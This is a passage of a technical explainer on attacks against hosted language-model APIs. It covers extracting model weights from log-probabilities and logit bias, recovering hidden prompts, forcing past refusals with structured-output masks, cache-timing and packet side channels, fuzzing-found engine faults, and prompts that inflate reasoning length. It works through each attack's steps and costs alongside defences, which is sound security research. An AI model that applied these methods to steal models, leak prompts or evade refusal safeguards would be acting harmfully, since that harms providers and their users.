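pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / S, where S = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by S makes the values add up to 1. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of pᵢ, which equals zᵢ − log S. It is 0 when the token's probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

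Suppose the travel agency's model has written "For Lisbon in March, pack your" and its whole vocabulary consists of four words.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | 3 | 64.4% | −0.44 | 86.5% | 45.5% |
| coat | 2 | 23.7% | −1.44 | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| sweater | 1 | 8.7% | −2.44 | 1.6% | 16.7% |
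| umbrella | 0 | 3.2% | −3.44 | 0.2% | 10.2% |

The engine divides every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits and favours the most likely token, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 0, the engine always picks the most likely token.

Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the engine would choose "jacket" 73 percent of the time and "coat" 27 percent. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 0.8 would leave the same two words.

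Top-K output, a different feature despite the similar name, returns the log-probabilities of the K most likely tokens alongside the answer. With K = 2, the caller would see the values for "jacket" and "coat" but not those for "sweater" or "umbrella".

Logit bias lets the caller add a number to the logit of a chosen token before softmax. A large negative bias practically bans the token, and a large positive one forces it. OpenAI's API used to accept biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request.

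### The last layer as a matrix

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that logits give away part of the model that produced them. All the layers before the last one turn the input text into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, which has one row per token and h columns:

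z = W g

A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of a few thousand. Each list of logits then has 100,000 entries, but only a few thousand numbers determine them all.

The table gives a small example with h = 2. It shows an invented W for the four words and the logits W produces for three prompts. The caller can see only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (2, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, −1) | Prompt C, g = (4, −1) |
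|---|---|---|---|---|
| jacket | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| coat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| sweater | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| umbrella | (1, −2) | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Column C equals column A plus twice column B. The column for any further prompt would also be a combination of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two entries. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, which shows that h = 2. If h had been 3, a third prompt would almost certainly have produced a column that was not a combination of A and B.

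The attacker can also recover W from columns A and B, up to an unknown linear transformation. Placed side by side, A and B equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. No number of further queries would identify that matrix, because for any invertible matrix G, the weights WG and the hidden vector G⁻¹g give exactly the same logits as W and g. For example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first entry of every hidden vector changes nothing the attacker can observe.

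Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues instead calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looked for a sharp drop in them. They first tested this on six open models whose dimensions they could check, and for five the estimate was off by at most 1. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 rather than the nominal 768, but they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

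### Recovering logits that the API hides

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. But several returned the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and accepted a logit bias, which together were enough to recover the full set of logits.

Since each log-probability is zᵢ − log S, subtracting one from another cancels S and leaves the difference between two logits. An unlikely token never appears among the top K, but the caller can push it there with a known bias, B, and then correct for it. If R is a reference token that appears in the same reply:

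z_R − zᵢ = (log-probability of R) − (log-probability of i) + B

In the Lisbon example with K = 2, "umbrella" is normally missing from the reply. A bias of 5 raises its logit from 0 to 5, and the reply then includes log-probabilities of −0.185 for "umbrella" and −2.185 for "jacket". Subtracting the "umbrella" value from the "jacket" value gives −2, and adding the bias of 5 gives 3, the true gap between the two logits.

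The caller learns only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. These differences are enough for the rank calculation. If the caller subtracts the "jacket" value in each column of the earlier table from every entry in that column, column C still equals A plus twice B.

If a service returns five log-probabilities, one has to be the reference, so each query reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Copying W for a model with h = 2,048 requires at least 2,048 such prompts, or about 51 million queries. Finding h alone takes far fewer queries, a little over a million, because a sample of slightly more than h tokens per prompt is enough.

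### What the attack cost and what it missed

The queries were affordable despite those numbers because each one was tiny and OpenAI's small models were cheap. The researchers also reduced the cost by reading several positions in each answer.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
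| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The researchers copied the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. According to one sentence in the paper, they succeeded on all five models, but the results table marks the other three as not attempted. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the team had permission to extract weights only from OpenAI's models.

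At OpenAI's request, the paper doesn't give the dimension of the GPT-3.5 models. The omission can't have kept the number secret for long, because a separate team led by Matthew Finlayson found the same weakness at about the same time and published an estimate.

The attack did not recover the layers before the last one, which produce the hidden vector and do most of the model's computation, so a copy of W is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract them, because those layers are not simple matrix multiplications. The hidden dimension gives some indication of the model's total size, which might interest a competitor, but the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. They were concerned that anyone could extract exact weights from a commercial model at all, using two documented fields that seemed harmless.

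OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out. The paper doesn't specify the changes but says they resemble the defences it recommends. A provider can replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which still lets developers exclude words but doesn't let them boost an unlikely token until it appears in the results. It can also refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. This second defence makes the attack take more queries but doesn't prevent it, because the researchers could recover logits without log-probabilities by adjusting biases and watching which token the model produced. Their best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, or 370,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

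A more unusual defence disguises how many dimensions the model has. The provider adds false columns to W and feeds them random noise too weak to affect the answers noticeably. In a demonstration, the researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Log-probabilities also contain information about the prompt, including instructions that the caller isn't supposed to see. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities.

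Their method, like the weight extraction, relies on the fact that h numbers determine all the logits. An attacker therefore needs the log-probabilities of only slightly more than h tokens at each step. A simple calculation turns these into the hidden vector, up to an unknown linear transformation. The second model takes one such vector for each token of the answer and outputs a guess at the prompt. The researchers trained it on 2 million instructions and the probabilities that open Llama models produced in response.

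The table shows how often the guess matched the hidden prompt word for word.

| Hidden prompts | Best earlier method, Llama 2 Chat | New method, Llama 2 Chat | New method, Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 23% | 51% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Ordinary conversation | 7% | 13% | 5% |

The method recovered much more when it used more of the answer. With only the first token, it recovered 24 percent of the instructions given to Llama 2 Chat. Later tokens help because an answer often returns to something in the prompt. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable once the answer reached "fear". The Llama 3 tests used shorter answers than the best Llama 2 tests, but prompts were still harder to recover from Llama 3 when the answers were the same length. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough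 safety training is the reason.

System instructions, which an attacker would most want, were much harder to recover. The guesses scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for overlap with the real tokens on two collections of instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. An attacker would probably recover the general subject and some of the wording, but rarely a usable copy.

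The method would also be very expensive to use against a hosted model. The researchers could run Llama on their own machines, but an attacker would have to collect the training data through the API. For a model with h = 4,096, using 16 tokens of each answer to 2 million prompts would require about 131 billion log-probabilities. Training on an open model and transferring the result worked poorly. The method scored 38 for overlap when trained on Llama 2 and applied to a Mistral model, compared with 61 for an older method that uses only the answer's text.

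An attacker may find it easier to extract the instructions with a forged system message, as in the study of chatbot plugins. A visitor to the travel agency's website wouldn't normally receive log-probabilities unless the agency's server forwards them or lets the browser write the request. Nazir and colleagues nevertheless warn businesses not to rely on the cost of such attacks, or on the model's training, to keep a prompt secret. An agency can avoid the problem by leaving passwords and confidential prices out of its instructions.

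### Structured output and refusals

Structured output also works by changing logits, but the service chooses the changes. A developer specifies a format, for instance a JSON record with a city and a list of clothes. At each step, the engine works out which tokens could continue a valid record and adds a mask to the logits:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + mᵢ, where mᵢ = 0 for a permitted token and −∞ for any other

The exponential of −∞ is 0, so the engine can never choose a forbidden token. If the format allowed only "coat" and "umbrella" in the Lisbon example, their probabilities would rise to 88 and 12 percent, keeping the same ratio as before. The set of allowed tokens changes as the answer grows. Some services also accept a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid strings of a language. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends using one to limit the model's output to those strings.

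A forced format can conflict with refusal training, because a refusal is usually an ordinary sentence and the format may not allow one. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 95 percent of the time and with an opening brace 5 percent of the time. If the format requires the brace, the mask raises the brace's probability to 100 percent. The model then continues from a beginning that looks compliant, much as it would after a prefill. It may still decline inside a text field or return an empty list, unless the format allows only fixed choices.

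This can also cause problems for honest developers. If the agency's format requires a number for the price of a tour and the model has no price, the engine will still force the model to produce a number.

A provider can resolve the conflict by allowing the engine to produce either a valid record or a refusal, and marking which one it returns. In Anthropic's format, for example, a refused request has its own stop reason, which the developer's program can check before it tries to read the record.

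The marker alone isn't enough, because if the mask still prevents the model from starting a refusal, only a separate filter can trigger the route. The engine also needs a way to abandon a record partway through, since it may become clear that a request is harmful only as the answer develops. The caller's format must not be able to remove either option.

### Controls that providers have withdrawn

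Between 2025 and 2026, the three largest American providers removed or restricted many of the fields described above.

Anthropic restricted these controls in stages. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1, launched in August 2025, did not accept temperature and top-p together. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value has caused an error, including on Opus 5. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 has also lost these controls, but requests containing them still succeed, with the values ignored.

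Google currently ignores the same three fields on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for them on future model generations. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation, dates the announcement to 21 July. Two related controls, which discourage the model from repeating words, already cause an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

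Google seems to have switched off a working log-probability feature in its Gemini 3 models. *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, by the developer rodrigomalara, dates the feature's general release on Google's cloud platform to 9 June 2025, when a caller could request log-probabilities for between 1 and 20 tokens. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later asked why the new models returned none although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Google's staff apparently replied that the service was working as intended and no longer returned them for any 3.X model. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that two preview models had supplied them until the day of the post.

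OpenAI's rules on probabilities and decoding controls depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In August 2025, Microsoft listed temperature, top-p, log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on the OpenAI reasoning models it sells through Azure. Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI applications, says that GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only if the caller sets the reasoning effort to "none". On GPT-5.4, the same condition applied to log-probabilities. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 still offers "none", so that model may still allow some access to probabilities. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is thinner. APIYI, a reseller, tells customers to remove temperature from one type of request, but this may reflect APIYI's own systems.

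Nazir and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some services had deprecated logit bias but not removed it. They described OpenAI's API as still offering both logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. Together, these are enough to work out the log-probability of any other token, but each one takes a series of queries. One user tested a GPT-5 chat model and reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, on OpenAI's forum, that it allowed logit bias but not log-probabilities. If the result is right, it is consistent with the rule against offering both.

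### Security reasons and engineering reasons

Providers' documentation doesn't support the conclusion that they withdrew these controls because of the extraction attack. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* advises against changing the sampling settings because Gemini 3's reasoning works best with the defaults. This is a plausible engineering reason, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer and a poor setting affects every one of them. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's diary, reports Anthropic's remark that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical answers. Developers might therefore lose less than they expect, but the remark doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the setting.

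Google gave no reason for withdrawing log-probabilities from Gemini 3. When LossFunctionary asked about their absence from a newer interface in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, they were told that Google had streamlined the interface. The timing is also evidence against the 2024 attack being the main cause. Google made log-probabilities generally available the year after its own researchers helped publish that attack, so it must have thought the remaining risk acceptable.

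Two other security motives are plausible but unconfirmed. One is to prevent distillation, because a copied model learns more from a list of probabilities than from a single chosen word. The other is to protect hidden reasoning. An answer's probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before it, so they might reveal some of that reasoning, just as they can reveal a prompt. This would fit OpenAI's decision to return log-probabilities on GPT-5.4 only when the model doesn't reason. But an engineering concern could also explain that decision. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it may give the answer's tokens probabilities close to 100 percent even if the reasoning was shaky, which would mislead developers.

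Removing sampling controls can improve security, whatever the motive. Carlini and colleagues warned that an unrestricted temperature or top-k setting might also leak logits over many queries.

### The cost to research and auditing

Log-probabilities are useful for studying calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are right. Developers also used log-probabilities in products. *Unlocking Gemini's Reasoning* (Berkowitz, 2025) describes how they could average the log-probabilities of an answer based on retrieved documents and use the result as an automatic quality check.

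Without log-probabilities, a researcher has to estimate the probability of an answer by repeating the request and counting the results. If the true probability is 80 percent, 100 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is practical for a few questions but expensive for thousands. Rare outputs require far more repetitions. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 attempts, whereas a single request could reveal its probability if the token was among those reported. The loss of log-probabilities would most affect auditors looking for rare but dangerous behaviour, although a harmful answer is a long sequence and no single token's probability measures its risk.

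Without access to a model's probabilities, auditors also lose a sensitive way to detect changes to it. If a provider quietly alters the model, its answers to most prompts may stay the same while the probabilities shift slightly.

The suggested replacements mainly help people who build products. Google recommends system instructions with explicit rules for developers who want more consistent answers, and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests adjusting the amount of reasoning or using structured output. These changes may make the travel agency's answers more uniform, but they don't let a researcher vary the randomness alone or measure the probabilities directly.

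Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* that providers should let customers send vectors, lists of numbers that act directly on the model, as well as text. In their test, an open Llama model sorted sentences into five categories. As the researchers supplied more labelled examples, automatically optimized text prompts soon stopped improving, while 32 learned vectors continued to improve. The researchers tuned those vectors using the model's weights, which API customers can't access, and they acknowledge that methods without such access generally do worse.

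Yang and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, also argue that vector inputs would not create a new kind of leak. An attacker would still see only the model's outputs, so vectors might make a search more efficient without increasing the information available in principle. They admit they have no formal proof. The 2024 attack shows why efficiency matters. Logit bias was also just an input, and attackers could recover logits without log-probabilities, but combining the two fields made the theft about ten times cheaper. Vectors would also be a problem for content filters, which can check a text prompt but not a list of numbers.

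Their proposal concerns inputs, so it wouldn't restore calibration researchers' access to probabilities. A provider could restore that access by returning log-probabilities to approved research accounts and refusing logit bias on those accounts. It should return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Letting auditors choose the tokens would be more convenient, but it would let them read any logit difference without using logit bias.

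## Requests that affect other users or exhaust the service

An inference engine runs many customers' requests on the same hardware at the same time. The techniques that make hosted models affordable also let one customer's request slow down another's, reveal something about it or, because of a bug, change its answer. This can happen even if the provider has withdrawn every decoding control and checks every field.

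### How requests come to share a machine

To produce a token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request. Engines therefore batch requests, reading the weights once to compute the next token for many requests together. In older systems, a batch ended only when its longest answer was finished, so a user with a short question might have to wait for another user's long answer. Modern engines use continuous batching, which updates the batch after every token so that a waiting request can immediately replace a finished one.

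To avoid processing all the earlier tokens again for each new one, the engine stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. This store is the key-value cache, and it takes up a lot of memory. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the size per token as:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

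The heads are parallel parts of a layer, each with its own keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes of cache per token. The tenth request in the travel agency's conversation has 2,150 input tokens and would take up about 282 megabytes. An answer of 16,000 tokens would take up 2.1 gigabytes, so nine of them would nearly fill a server's 20-gigabyte cache.

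Prefix sharing saves work when two requests begin with the same tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the engine can reuse them whatever comes next. "What should I pack for Lisbon in March?" and the same question about May match up to the name of the month. If one visitor writes "Hello" first, the two questions have no common beginning and the engine can't reuse anything. (Real services usually require a much longer match than this.)

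### What a fast reply can reveal

The first token of an answer arrives sooner if the engine has already processed the beginning of the prompt and cached the result. The caller can measure this time to first token. If the provider shares the cache among all its customers, a fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

Suppose a law firm has a hosted model check a 5,000-token draft of a merger announcement. Someone with another account has a copy of the draft and wants to know whether anyone is working on it. The first token takes about 400 milliseconds for a new prompt of that length and 150 for a cached one, but network delays blur the difference, and the request may reach a machine that doesn't hold the cached copy. Say that half the replies to cached prompts arrive within 200 milliseconds, along with 1 percent of the replies to new ones. If the caller initially put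 the chance that someone had sent the draft at 10 percent, a reply within 200 milliseconds raises it to 85 percent:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.85

A slower reply lowers the chance to about 5 percent. The caller can't measure again to be sure, because their first request put the draft in the cache.

This attack can confirm a guess, but using it to discover unknown text is much harder. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) considered extracting a stranger's prompt one token at a time, by trying possible next tokens and looking for the fast reply. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single mistake would have ruined every later guess. They suspect that extraction would be easier if the prompt were a known form with a few blanks for personal details, because the attacker would only have to choose among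 a limited number of complete prompts.

### Testing 17 providers for shared caches

Gu and colleagues also tested which commercial services had such caches. In September and October 2024 they audited 17 API providers, using prompts of 5,000 random letters that no other customer could plausibly have sent. For each test they collected 250 response times for likely cache hits and 250 for misses. For each likely hit, one account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and then a second account sent a prompt whose first 95 percent was identical. For each miss, they sent a new random prompt.

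They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_hit(t) be the share of times in the first set that are no longer than t, and F_miss(t) the same for the second. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = the maximum over all t of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)

If 70 percent of the likely hits arrived within 200 milliseconds and only 5 percent of the misses did, D would be at least 0.65. Without caching, both sets come from the same distribution and D should be small. The researchers reported caching only if the probability of getting such a large D without caching was below 1 in 100 million, and they tightened this threshold when they ran several tests. With 250 response times in each set, D has to be nearly 0.3 to meet the threshold.

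Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Azure and OpenAI did so only for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, which matched the companies' documentation.

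The attack would have worked fairly well on single requests. The researchers scored how well response times separated the likely hits from the misses. Most services scored around 0.8, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the three services where they varied the prompt's length, the score was stable above about 1,000 tokens but fell to chance for very short prompts. A long contract pasted into a prompt is therefore a better target than a question about packing for Lisbon.

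A provider could have a cache even when the timing test didn't detect one. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens read from its cache, so the researchers knew they had produced cache hits, but they found no difference in timing. They also learned from these counts that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

The researchers also concluded from the timing that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, which OpenAI had not published. They had found prefix caching, which fits a decoder-only Transformer because each token depends only on earlier ones. In designs where tokens also depend on later text, a cached beginning is useless once the ending changes.

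The researchers told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The audit describes services as they were two years ago, and a provider can change its caching without customers noticing.

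### Separating the caches

Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users, because one user's prompts can no longer speed up another's replies. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep most of the savings, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. The exception is text that many users share. If 1,000 customers use the same 2,000-token instructions for a coding assistant, one shared copy takes up 262 megabytes in the example model, while separate copies take up 262 gigabytes. With separate caches, the provider also has to process the instructions 1,000 times.

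Separation by account doesn't protect visitors to the travel agency's website from one another, because all their requests use the agency's account. If visitors upload long documents, such as passports or medical letters, the agency can start each visitor's prompt with a different random string so that the prompts no longer match. The agency then loses the saving on its own instructions between visitors but keeps it within each conversation.

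A provider could instead keep a shared cache and delay replies that use it so that they take as long as the others. This would still save computation, but customers would no longer get faster replies. The provider would also have to hide signs of a cache hit in everything else it sends back. More than half of the APIs in the audit reported the server's processing time, often in undocumented headers, and a count of cached tokens or a discount on the bill would reveal a hit without any timing.

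### What an eavesdropper learns from a streamed answer

Streaming can leak information about an answer to anyone who can observe the network, such as the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi, even if they have no account with the provider. The observer sees the encrypted packets that carry the answer, and encryption hides their contents but not their sizes or arrival times.

If the service sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. A packet with "jacket" is two bytes longer than one with "coat". A single length reveals little, but Weiss and colleagues (2024), cited by Gu and colleagues, partly reconstructed encrypted answers from sequences of token lengths. The gaps between packets can also reveal which passages are predictable. In some engines, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in quick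 bursts.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) classifies the topic of the prompt rather than reconstructing the answer. The topic alone might be enough for an employer or a government. The attack uses the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets during ordinary streaming, whereas earlier attacks measured token lengths, the total length of the answer or the effect of a cache.

How much the eavesdropper can conclude depends on how common the topic is. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is about a banned political movement, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the others. Among 10,000 conversations, it would flag about 101, and only one would be a real match. A flag would therefore be poor evidence against any one person, but the eavesdropper would have 99 percent fewer people to watch.

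Padding hides token lengths by adding meaningless bytes. If the service fills every piece up to 32 bytes, "coat" and "jacket" are the same size. An answer of 150 tokens then takes 4,800 bytes instead of perhaps 600, which is still a negligible amount of data. Random amounts of padding use less data but leave more of the pattern visible.

Padding doesn't hide the timing or the number of pieces. To hide those, the service can collect tokens and send them at fixed intervals, which makes the answer appear less smoothly. A customer can also turn streaming off and receive the whole answer at once. The eavesdropper can still see the answer's total size and how long it took, but not the sequence of pieces that *Whisper Leak* analyses. A clinic or a law firm may accept a few extra seconds of waiting for this protection.

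### Valid requests that break the engine

These leaks occur even when the engine works as its developers intended. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, for behavior their developers did not intend.

Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. The fuzzer GRIEF sends only valid requests and varies their timing, whereas a typical fuzzer sends malformed data. Each input to GRIEF is a schedule, which might send one request at the start, send a second 5 milliseconds later and cancel the first after 20 milliseconds. GRIEF changes the times, adds or removes events and joins parts of different schedules. It keeps the schedules that put the server under unusual strain and varies those further. It also builds the prompts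 itself, so it controls which requests begin with the same text and can send an identical prompt under different conditions.

If the same prompt produces a different answer on a busy server, the cause may be a bug or a small rounding difference that changed the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. To tell these apart, GRIEF replays the schedule with the engine set to pick the most likely token and finds the first token that differs from the original answer. Suppose the original answer had "coat" and the replay has "jacket". If the replay gives them probabilities of 44 and 45 percent, GRIEF treats the change as harmless. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 99 percent, rounding can't explain the original choice, and GRIEF reports a fault.

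Zhao and colleagues report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. The engines' developers confirmed ten.

| Type of fault | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers or failed isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe delays | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes | 2 | 1 |

Two of the confirmed faults have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. A confirmed fault is one that the developers reproduced and accepted as real, but had not necessarily fixed. The researchers withheld the exact triggers where servers might still be vulnerable.

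The corrupted answers are the most worrying because they look normal. In one test, the victim's request was a school maths problem about a woman who receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the request ran alone. When a second request triggered a fault in the key-value cache, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, with a fluent explanation that left out the friend's 24, and the server reported no error. A visitor to the travel agency's website could receive a wrong price in the same way, and the agency would probably blame the model.

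The attacker apparently can't choose which wrong answer the victim gets. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the victim's corrupted answer stayed the same. The paper elsewhere describes a wrong value as copied from another request, which doesn't fit this example because 63 is the sum of two numbers from the victim's own problem. The fault, catalogued as CVE-2026-7141, therefore looks more like a way to sabotage other customers' answers than to read their prompts.

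One of the delays was nearly as bad as a crash. Eight clients were using a vLLM server and normally received their first token after a median of 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time, for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal once the ninth client stopped. The request had overloaded the loop that drives every request on the server, and the operating system kept interrupting that loop. Scheduling requests more fairly would not have helped, because the loop that does the scheduling was not running. A monitor that checks only whether the server is up would have missed the problem, so an operator should regularly send a test request and time the response.

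The crash affected SGLang servers that offer LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model for different customers. When several valid requests for different adapters arrived close together on a busy server, the engine's record of active adapters stopped matching those it had loaded, and the process shut down. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the request schedule crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

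The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, mostly with a very small model, and did not test any commercial service. Large providers may use different or heavily modified engines. But a provider that builds on vLLM or SGLang can inherit such faults, and checking individual requests won't reveal them because every request is valid. Installing updates promptly helps with known faults. Running sensitive customers' requests on separate servers also protects against unknown ones, but makes batches smaller and less efficient.

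### Templates and embeddings supplied by the caller

The contents of a single request can also make an engine fail, especially if the provider's public server forwards fields it doesn't recognise. Chat templates and embeddings are risky because they are more complicated than text or a number.

A chat template is a small program with loops and conditions. An engine that accepts a template from the request runs the caller's program on the provider's machine. A template that takes very long to finish can occupy a processor that other customers' requests need. The safest fix is to reject all templates except the provider's own. If customers need their own, the provider can approve each one in advance, or run it in a restricted process with limits on time and memory.

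Embeddings in a request are lists of numbers that replace the prompt's tokens. They usually arrive as packed binary data with a description of the size and layout. If the description is false and the engine doesn't check it, the engine may read or write outside the memory reserved for the data. This can crash the server and, in the worst case, let the caller run code on it. The engine should check the type, size and layout before it unpacks the data. A provider whose customers send only text should turn off embedding input.

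### Using up the server with long answers

An attacker may not need a bug to exhaust a service, because a short request can make the model do a lot of work. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a meaningless-looking string of 20 tokens that makes a reasoning model begin by expressing doubt, after which it keeps reconsidering its answer. On simple maths problems, a small DeepSeek model wrote an average of 13,346 tokens instead of 424, or 31.5 times as many.

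That result required full access to the model's weights. Strings developed on open models had a weaker effect on commercial services. OpenAI's o3 wrote about 800 tokens instead of 360 on the same kind of problem. A version of the attack that doesn't need the weights lengthened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers from 240 to 2,860 tokens. On harder tasks, where the normal answers were already long, it only roughly tripled their length.

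Miao and colleagues tested defences on a simulated service running on one graphics processor. A request arrived every two to four seconds, and 10 percent were attacks. They mainly measured the number of running requests, meaning those the server is working on at once. This number depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one runs. If one arrives every three seconds and runs for six, about two are running at any time. An attack that makes the model write 15,000 tokens at 60 tokens a second runs for more than four minutes, so even occasional attacks accumulate.

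| Condition | Running requests | Time to first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens per request | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |
| Blocking the attacker's single IP address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Blocking when the attacker changes addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
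| Rate limit for each user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

The length limit worked best because it directly restricts the long reasoning that makes the attack use so much compute. It also cuts off legitimate customers whose problems need long reasoning. Monitoring for excessive reasoning did equally well by this measure. It missed up to 65.6 percent of the attacks, but catching some was enough to reduce the load because an account with three flagged answers was banned for ten minutes.

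The rate limit had almost no effect. It allowed each user 20 requests a minute, but the attacker sent only about two a minute in total across 20 accounts, so each account sent roughly one request every ten minutes. The experiment shows that a limit on the number of requests doesn't stop an attack that needs few of them, but it doesn't show that a stricter limit on tokens would fail.

Stopping suspicious answers early apparently made matters worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attacks using up the freed capacity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a steady rate of requests, because shorter answers should leave fewer requests running at once. The worse result may be due to chance or to how the researchers implemented the defence.

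The other columns also make the attack look less severe. Without any defence, other customers waited 40 milliseconds for their first token instead of 22, which nobody would notice, and then received text about a quarter more slowly. Only 17 percent of the server's key-value cache was in use. The provider was paying for a lot of useless computation, but the attack did not come close to exhausting the service.

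### When the memory fills up

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. They sent a vLLM server a mix of normal requests and attacks that lengthen answers. When attacks made up half to three quarters of the traffic, normal users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token. Continuous batching protected them because a long answer occupies one place in the batch while short requests keep passing through the others.

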